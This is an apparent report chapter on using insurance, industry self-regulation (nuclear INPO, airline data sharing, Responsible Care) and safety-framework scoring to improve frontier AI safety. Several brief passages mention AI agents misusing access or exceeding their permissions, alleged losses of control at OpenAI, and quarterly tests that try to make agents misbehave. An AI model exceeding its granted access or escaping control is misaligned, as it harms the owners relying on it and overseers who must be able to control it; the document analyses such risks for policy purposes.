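The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination of inspection and insurance to the United States in 1866. An early monthly report, in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, covers 332 boilers. The January 1871 report, reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), covers 1,030. Inspectors found 431 defects that month and considered 163 of them dangerous, or about one dangerous defect for every six boilers. The company,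 now called HSB, writes in its history that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers.

Even so, 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. That total doesn't show how many explosions the inspectors prevented, but insurance was voluntary, and inspectors didn't visit sawmill owners who had never bought a policy. Legislators eventually passed laws that covered such owners. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, and American mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915.

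Nuclear accidents are far rarer than boiler explosions, so insurers have little loss data. They are also much larger. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion to clean up, and the plant's owner had only $300 million of property insurance. The next year, utilities founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its clients. NEIL can pay up to $2.75 billion for nuclear damage at one site. If claims exhaust its funds, it can charge members up to ten times their normal yearly premium, so one careless plant can cost all the others money.

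Accidents at nuclear plants are too rare to show which plants are well managed, so NEIL bases its premiums partly on the ratings that the industry's own peer reviewers give each plant. Plants with better ratings get discounts. It is hard to tell how much the discounts change what plants do, because the federal regulator can shut a plant and executives have other reasons to avoid a poor rating. Those pressures probably matter more than the premium.

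Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging precedent for AI. In a 2019 study of cyber policies filed with American state regulators, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found that some insurers charged a flat rate, others adjusted it for factors such as the client's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones considered particular security measures. Two years later, Britain's Royal United Services Institute concluded that cyber insurance was improving security less than policymakers had hoped.

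Lawyers were one reason insurers learned so little. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often ran breach investigations and discouraged written reports, because a plaintiff might later obtain them. The insurers, who often paid the bill, then had trouble finding out what had gone wrong. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that the same tools will do much better for AI.

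Cyber insurers did have one clear success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Insurers' leverage grew when ransomware claims soared. American cyber premiums more than doubled in the year to late 2021, according to the broker Marsh, and many insurers turned away applicants who had not adopted this safeguard.

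Multi-factor authentication was a good requirement because insurers can easily check for it and it stops a common kind of attack. So far, few controls for AI risk meet both conditions. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a financial interest in showing that those controls fall short, but multi-factor authentication won't stop an AI agent from misusing access its owner gave it.

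### Cover for businesses that use AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies neither expressly covered nor excluded AI. Insurers are now removing this ambiguity, more often by excluding AI than by covering it, according to the law firm Fenwick.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, described in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. A narrower version, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only the cover for libel and similar claims. Another Insurance Services Office *Exclusion* (2025) applies to policies that cover injuries and damage from a company's products.

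The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which is a vague phrase. Suppose a clinic's receptionist asks a chatbot to draft instructions for a patient, checks them carelessly and sends them out with the wrong dose. The insurer will blame the chatbot so that the exclusion applies, and the clinic will respond that the receptionist was at fault. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage.

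Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted its own, broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI liability policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Kenneally told Hinton that most companies haven't bought a policy specifically for AI, and that many have lost cover without knowing it.

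AIUC ties its insurance to certification under AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An outside auditor checks the company that sells the agent against requirements for security, reliability and accountability, among other things. At least every three months, testers try to make the agent misbehave, and the insurer uses the results to help decide what to charge. The Hartford company did much the same with boilers, but an agent, unlike a boiler, can change when its maker updates the software.

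Nearly all of this pressure falls on businesses that use AI or build products on someone else's model. A bank that loses its AI cover might put a person back in charge of loan decisions or buy a certified chatbot. But it can't make the developer of the underlying model protect the weights or test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The bank's insurer also has little reason to ask for these measures, since the bank's policy would never pay for a pandemic.

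Some of the pressure can still reach developers, because a customer that can't insure against a model's mistakes may ask the developer to cover the losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's listing documents disclose uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses with no upper limit. These give a developer a strong reason to prevent the failures that customers are likely to claim for, which are mostly routine.

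### What cover the developers have

Frontier developers have little insurance for their size. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a Financial Times report from October 2025, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though another person familiar with the policy said it was much lower. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in several multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

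Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, told the paper that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that supply models. He said insurers can't afford a mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". An insurer can cover a million drivers because they don't all crash on the same day, but a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once, and their claims would arrive together.

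In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, and Semafor reported that some of the money was to come from Anthropic's own funds.

In its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Anthropic also warned that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so readers can't infer much from them about how likely a catastrophe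 is. But an insurer can't threaten to withdraw cover it doesn't sell, so the warnings are good evidence that no insurer has much power over how Anthropic handles the worst risks.

Insurance for directors and officers may give insurers more influence. It pays when investors or others sue a company's managers, so managers want it for their own protection. Sellers reports that its cost is rising for Anthropic. Before renewing a policy, an insurer could ask whether the board reads the company's safety reports. But it would probably care most about whether managers had misled investors, since many of the claims it pays are about that.

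To judge a developer's safety, an insurer would also need inside access. According to EconoFact, assessing a cyber insurance client can require deep technical expertise and intrusive access to its internal systems. METR's team at Anthropic and the four assessors at OpenAI have some of both. An insurer could use their conclusions the way NEIL uses peer reviews, but employees might talk less freely to an evaluator whose findings could raise their company's premium.

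### Why a billion-dollar policy changes little

If a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, the expected cost is $100 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford as a premium. But an insurer would need a thousand years of those premiums to pay the claim, and the loss could come in the first year.

To be sure of paying, the insurer would have to keep close to $100 billion available. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, they would need $5 billion, fifty times the expected loss. Insurers reduce this cost by using the same capital to back many unrelated risks, but even the largest have limits. S&P Global expects them to struggle to fully insure the biggest data centres, at $20 billion to $30 billion per site, even though insurers have centuries of experience with fires and floods.

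The developer therefore buys a policy with a $1 billion limit. Suppose it also has $20 billion of its own to lose. The table shows who would bear the loss, and what each party would gain from a safeguard that halved the yearly chance of disaster.

| Who bears the loss | Amount | Expected cost per year | Gain per year from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million |
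| Developer | $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $79 billion | $79 million | $39.5 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |

If the safeguard costs $15 million a year, society comes out $35 million ahead. But the insurer can't afford to take more than $0.5 million off the premium, which is 1 percent of the safeguard's $50 million total benefit. Even with that discount, the safeguard is worth only $10.5 million to the developer, so the developer won't adopt it. The policy also creates no moral hazard here, because the developer would lose its $20 billion with or without insurance.

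Larger damages would not help. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a claim would use up a company's assets and insurance, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

A richer developer has more to lose. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If all of it were available to pay claims, Anthropic would bear $99 billion of the $100 billion loss and its insurer the rest, so the safeguard would easily be worth buying. However, Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so much less than $131 billion might be left for victims. A $1 trillion loss would exceed Anthropic's funds in any case.

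### Compulsory cover and government backing

Trout concludes that insurers could do a good deal for safety at frontier developers, but are unlikely to without a law. He proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The law would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. It would also ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the company would then set its own conditions. He thinks a broad requirement that covered routine risks would work less well.

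American nuclear law shows how such companies could raise more money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every large reactor in the country have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

Suppose the seven American developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion after an accident at any one of them. Together they could cover $70 billion of the $100 billion loss. Halving the risk would save them an expected $35 million a year, so they would have good reason to insist on the $15 million safeguard. Each would also have a reason to watch the other six. A real scheme would have to set contributions by company size, since $10 billion is a much heavier burden for some developers than for others.

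Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, calls for a federal backstop like the Price-Anderson Act and hopes it will speed up the use of AI. A backstop could bring insurers back by capping their payouts. But if taxpayers cover everything above the cap for free, developers have no more reason to prevent the largest losses than they had before, and may have less. The government could charge for its coverage, but it would have the same trouble as insurers setting the price.

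Allen also proposes a national database of AI incidents, a working group on exclusions, and licensed verifiers. The database is the easiest of his ideas to defend, because insurers can't set prices sensibly without loss data, and none of them has enough of its own.

Another suggestion is to use catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* discusses. Investors in these bonds earn a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in capital from outside the insurance industry. They work best when everyone can agree on whether the disaster has happened. That is easy when the trigger is a hurricane's wind speed, but much harder when it is an AI system's part in causing an epidemic.

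All these schemes need someone to estimate the risk, and nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The expected cost in the example would be $1 billion a year if the chance were 1 in 100, and $10 million if it were 1 in 10,000. Supporters can fairly reply that NEIL doesn't need exact odds to charge a badly run plant more than a well-run one. An insurer could rank AI developers in the same way, but it couldn't use that ranking to work out how much they should spend on safety in total.

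Trout also discusses the objection that compulsory insurance could crowd out regulation, because legislators might think they had already dealt with the problem. The history of boilers is mildly reassuring, since insurers inspected boilers first and the law later built on their inspections.

A single insurer for the whole industry would spread a good safeguard quickly, but if its checklist left out a hazard, no insurer would ask any developer about it. Still, the insurer might prefer developers to test their models in different ways, because it would have to pay several claims at once if the same flaw affected several of them.

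For risks too large to insure, Noema proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. These would make a company pay for the danger it created while it still has the money. If an incident did $10 million of harm but had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster, the company would owe about $1 billion in punitive damages. American courts would probably not allow that award without a change in the law. It would be 100 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

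## What nuclear power, aviation and chemicals show about shared practice

Frontier developers have shared safety practices for only about three years, which is too short to judge whether those practices prevent disasters. Nuclear operators, airlines and chemical companies have shared theirs for decades. Each industry started sharing after accidents that frightened the public. Researchers have since measured some of the results, which differ widely.

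### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. Water escaped through the valve and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators apparently took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and someone closed a backup valve after about twenty minutes, so the mistake did no serious harm.

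Several people understood how much worse the incident could have been, according to the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, wrote in an internal memo that damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" at full power. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and an engineer at another utility pointed out the same kind of danger. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated the incident, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

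On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed. They saw the pressurizer filling up and cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The reactor lost water for more than two hours, and the fuel overheated. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 incident, later defended them in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014).

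Nobody had the job of passing a warning on. Commercial rivalry does not explain the silence, because utilities mostly served separate areas and the sender would not have lost customers. Staff at Three Mile Island might not have used a warning anyway. People with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and the training department often took months to read them and held one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere.

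### How the nuclear institute inspects its members

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The most detailed public account of its methods is in *Changing Business as Usual*, in which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about twenty members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real startups and shutdowns. INPO discouraged checklists because a plant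 can meet every item on a list and still be badly run.

Borrowed inspectors also bring ideas back to their own plants. An engineer who sees a better maintenance routine at another plant can propose it to her employer the next month. INPO posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant they came from. The industry had no such channel in 1977.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but once a year its president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities, 26 of them at the time, in a private room. He reads out every site's grade, and an executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. One executive said the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Peers may then offer to lend the weak plant some of their staff. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO names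 only the plants with a 1.

The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed well over a hundred people about this system. His book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes a dramatic improvement in the industry's standards and treats INPO as a major cause. The industry's self-regulation worked alongside government oversight. INPO met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants, so an executive who ignored his peers could expect to hear from the government.

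### The test at Peach Bottom

INPO's peer pressure failed for more than two years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential letter to the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, but found management defensive. The plant's grade improved slightly, to a 4, in late 1986. Around the same time the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional.

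The engineers found operators asleep on duty. They told the company's managers and, when that brought no result, went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the regulator received the report on March 24, 1987, and ordered a shutdown on March 31. The company's later inquiry collected accounts of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

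*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown order, but Pate's own letter doesn't support that, since he wrote that the engineers had blown the whistle. INPO had graded the plant correctly but could not close it. The regulator took only a week to order the shutdown once it knew what was happening in the control room.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown. The company's recovery plan put most of the blame on the operators, but an industry panel assembled by INPO told senior management that the real problem was the company's head office. INPO gave the plant the lowest grade again that September. In a letter, Pate urged the board to hold executives accountable, and he asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million,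 its largest penalty until then, and fined 33 operators individually, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

Oil spill investigators treated Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's authority. The case also shows how much that authority depended on the NRC. INPO could tell a board that its managers had failed, but the board had much more reason to listen once the plant had stopped earning money and could not restart without the NRC's permission.

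### What could explain the improvement

A reactor shuts itself down automatically when its instruments detect a dangerous imbalance. Frequent unplanned shutdowns suggest poor maintenance or training, and each one stresses the plant. In 1980, the median American reactor had 7.3 of them. From 1998 to 2000 the median was zero, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). A median of zero means only that at least half the reactors had none. The averages in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FY2005 Long-Term Industry Trend Results* ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 per plant per year between 1996 and 2005, still far below the 1980 median.

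Other figures moved the same way. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) reports that workers' collective radiation exposure at boiling water reactors fell from 859 man-rem per reactor in 1980 to 184 in 1997, and that the rate of industrial accidents fell by nearly 80 percent. The institute is the industry's lobby, but outsiders can check these figures far more easily than a claim about safety culture.

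It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Federal regulation also changed after the same accident. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) credits the improvement to measures such as keeping at least two federal inspectors at every site and requiring plants to report serious events immediately, and doesn't list INPO among the major changes. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell note that closer federal monitoring in the late 1980s led to unprecedented shutdowns of several plants, some lasting years. Such shutdowns would have given managers at other plants a strong reason to improve safety, even with little pressure from their peers.

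Utilities also had a financial reason to share safety practices, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops producing electricity. As plants became safer between 1980 and 2000, the share of its possible output that the median plant could supply rose from 62.7 to 91.1 percent.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied the sale of about half of America's reactors by price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors relative to the rest. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in such research and found a much smaller effect, which became insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. In any case, the sales came too late to explain the fall in shutdowns during the 1980s and most of the 1990s.

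INPO and the NRC probably made each other more effective. INPO could say frankly what was wrong with a plant because it would not fine anyone, and utilities took its advice because the NRC might fine them.

### How airlines pool their close calls

U.S. airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, killing 841 people. In February 1997, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. Later that year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal.

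Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007). The team began with the kinds of accident that killed the most people, including those in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. For these, analysts reconstructed ten well-documented crashes step by step, listed every point at which something had gone wrong, and proposed 106 possible remedies. Another group then assessed whether the industry could build the remedies, pay for them and have them in place soon enough. This left eight safety projects. The team later did the same for other kinds of accident.

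Participation was voluntary, but each organisation sent someone senior enough to commit it to action, and everyone was expected to support the team's decisions once they were made. The team chose remedies by how much risk they removed per dollar. It estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs.

The team's analysts estimated that by late 2007 its work had removed 73 percent of the risk of fatal accidents. That figure depends partly on their own judgement of how much the team's projects would have reduced the danger in past crashes. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the fatality risk fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, and gives some credit to new aircraft and new regulations. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a few more or fewer would change the percentage noticeably.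 Even so, the fall was large, and some old causes of crashes have almost disappeared.

As accidents became rarer, the team could learn less from them, so it turned to incidents in which nobody was hurt. Since about 2007, a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing has combined flight recordings and voluntary reports from many airlines. By April 2011 it had access to recordings from 7.7 million flights and 83,000 reports from airline staff, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit. By 2018 the programme's members carried out 99 percent of American airline operations.

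The whole industry had adopted a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The pooled reports showed that it sometimes sounded when pilots thought there was no danger, and that they were learning to ignore it. Analysts found what was triggering these warnings, and the team made two changes that reduced the false alarms. A single airline might have attributed the same complaints to a few impatient pilots.

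### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Crash investigators learn about a mistake only when it ends in a crash. If one such mistake in a thousand causes a crash, the other 999 crews know something useful but have a strong reason to keep quiet, because they could lose their licences if they report it. FAA (2016) describes its approach as meant to solve this problem of operators hiding honest mistakes for fear of punishment.

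The NBAA's *Safety Data Collection Analysis Sharing Quick Facts* (2025) describes a programme through which American airline staff can report safety problems. Staff face reduced enforcement or none for reports the programme accepts. In 2017, a crew reported that they had landed on a taxiway instead of the runway, and explained that the taxiway lights were the only ones they had seen. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and airport staff could fix it before another crew made the same mistake. The pilots might have said much less to an investigator who had set out to punish them.

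Despite this protection, the FAA still takes legal action against reckless or deliberate violations, and it can revoke an airline's right to fly. It also can't control what courts do with the reports. The Flight Safety Foundation has called for laws to keep them out of lawsuits, because people could stop providing safety data if prosecutors and plaintiffs can obtain it.

Pooled data also helps only if somebody acts on it. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to review the available data regularly, and ignoring recommendations. It found that the FAA's air traffic organisation had "multiple opportunities" to spot the danger, according to FedScoop. Unlike at Three Mile Island, where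 the warning never arrived, the agency responsible already had much of the evidence. But the data was hard to interpret. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that estimates of close calls near the airport, including the first ones from the sharing programme, conflicted.

### What Responsible Care did and didn't change

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is the best test of shared practice without inspectors, because researchers could compare its members with the many chemical companies that never joined. The Canadian industry launched it in 1985, after the Bhopal disaster. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing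 for emergencies, and in the early years they assessed their own progress.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Plants generally became cleaner, but those of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved more slowly than those of non-members.

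Members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme, such as having older plants. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods to try to separate the effect of joining from the characteristics of companies that choose to join. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. This may be because membership reassured regulators and neighbours, leaving companies under less pressure to clean up.

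The same two economists found nearly the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013, they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a fall of 69 percent. Both estimates rely on a factor assumed to influence whether a company joins but not how its plants perform, and critics can always dispute that assumption. But the difference makes sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, kills its own workers and attracts news coverage, while steady emissions mostly harm people outside the company and get little attention. The programme seems to have worked where members already had strong reasons to improve.

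*Changing Business as Usual* judges Responsible Care more favourably than the pollution studies do. It notes that the council can expel members, but attributes the programme's success mainly to executives from leading firms pressing laggards at industry meetings. Nuclear executives also pressed laggards, but they had grades from independent inspectors, whereas chemical executives in the 1990s relied mostly on what other firms said about themselves.

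In the 2000s the council addressed the programme's most obvious weakness by making outside certification compulsory. The certificate covers a company's management system but not its emissions, so a company could in principle be certified without reducing them. Both pollution studies cover only the weaker programme that existed before this change.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

| Condition | Nuclear power | Airlines | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
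|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Peers every two years, plus federal inspectors on site | Federal inspectors and pooled flight data | Members assessed themselves | Evaluators inside two developers, by invitation |
| Industry sanctions | Peer pressure, with insurance at stake | Peer pressure | Expulsion, on paper | Peer pressure |
| Regulator in reserve | Can shut a plant | Can ground an airline | Enforces the law, but not the industry's codes | Some powers in the EU, few in the US |
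| Measurable outcomes | Shutdowns, radiation doses | Deaths, close calls | Emissions, accidents | No agreed measure |
| Fear of a shared disaster | Strong after 1979 | Strong after 1996 | Strong after Bhopal | Growing since the Hugging Face attack |

Frontier AI developers are only partly inspected. METR's team at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI are there by invitation, and most other developers have nothing comparable. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, enough for about 400 staff on industry salaries. The Frontier Model Forum has about 3 percent of that budget, although its members are much richer than the utilities, and it does no inspections. Nuclear plants also change slowly enough for a visit every two years to be useful. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so its inspectors would have to be there more or less permanently.

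AI developers would find it even harder to borrow inspectors from rivals. A visiting engineer at a nuclear plant learns little that could hurt her host commercially, while an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal. INPO's visits are useful in large part because the visiting engineers take what they learn back to their own plants. Independent evaluators avoid the commercial problem, but they have no developer of their own to take lessons back to.

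No industry body can punish a frontier developer, but this matters less than it seems because INPO has few formal penalties either. Its grades work because members care what their peers think, and because their insurer charges badly rated plants more and would probably drop a utility that left INPO. AI developers could copy the private meeting of chief executives fairly easily, but they would first need an inspector whose grades they all accepted, because a grade that one company disputed would probably just start an argument.

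Whether AI developers face a regulator that can step in when shared practice fails depends on the jurisdiction. The European Commission can fine a developer and require it to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The US government has held up individual models, but no American agency licenses developers the way the NRC licenses reactors, and California's fines are far too small to put the kind of pressure on developers that the shutdown order put on Peach Bottom's operator. If the American developers' planned standards body goes ahead without federal oversight, it will use INPO's method but lack the backing of a regulator, which is what made executives take INPO seriously.

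AI has no agreed measure of safety that outsiders can follow from year to year. The nearest equivalent to a nuclear plant's unplanned shutdown might be an AI agent exceeding its permissions. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, but nobody can tell whether that is a lot without figures from other developers, counted in the same way. A common count would be useful, but it would also give each company a reason to define a loss of control narrowly, especially if regulators used it. INPO complained that the NRC was using its members' numbers in this way, to compare plants and put pressure on utilities. Aviation's answer was to protect people who report, but California's reporting rule does not promise developers leniency in return.

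AI developers fear a shared disaster, but less than nuclear operators did in 1979. The Hugging Face attack alarmed the whole industry. But a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, so a rival may benefit from one company's accident. Utilities with local monopolies could not win each other's customers this way. This competition may be one reason to doubt that other industries can copy INPO. Its former president, James Ellis, took up that question in a talk at Stanford, CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*.

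Airlines compete hard and still share their close calls, so competition alone doesn't prevent companies from sharing safety information. An airline can describe how a crew nearly landed on a taxiway without giving its rivals a commercial advantage, and an AI developer can do the same when it describes a jailbreak.

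## How far the minimum standard has risen among AI developers

There is no agreed measure of safety, so researchers have to judge whether the minimum standard has risen among AI developers by scoring what the companies promise and disclose. The companies' promises have improved more clearly than their conduct, and the leading companies have improved more than the weakest.

### Scoring the frameworks

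The most detailed scores come from SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of the twelve companies in METR's comparison on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one, with wording such as "we may" scoring lower than "we will".

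Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent, G42 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, and Nvidia and xAI 16 each.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a senior officer in charge of risk but 0 for having a management risk committee, while G42 scored 25 and 90. If those were the only criteria and counted equally, Anthropic would get 37.5 percent and G42 57.5, but a company that copied the better practice on each would get 82.5.

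Across all 65 criteria, the peer ceiling is 54 percent. The median company could therefore triple its score without inventing anything, but it would still fall 46 points short of the full benchmark. The room for improvement varies between the four parts of the study:

| Part of the framework | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% | 55 points |
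| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% | 22 points |

Copying would help most with governance, where companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks or from each other. Analysis would benefit least, because nobody has yet worked out good ways to measure the risk from a frontier model or decide how much is acceptable. On some criteria, companies have almost nothing to copy. For example, nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and none scored above 10 percent.

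The ceiling is a rough estimate. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to pick out scores that were too generous. Some of the ceiling also depends on G42's framework, which SaferAI helped write and which came third. Without G42, the best score for a management risk committee would fall from 90 percent to 25 percent.

Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leaders may be able to learn from smaller companies. But a company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can also promise a great deal without expecting the promises to constrain it.

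### How similar frameworks can be so weak

METR found about 82 percent of its nine common elements across twelve companies' policies, but the same policies had a median score of 18 percent from SaferAI. These results are compatible because METR recorded whether each element was present, while SaferAI graded how much the company had committed to. For example, all twelve companies meet METR's definition of accountability by stating an intention to set up oversight, but SaferAI gave seven of them zero for internal audit and eight zero for having an executive risk officer.

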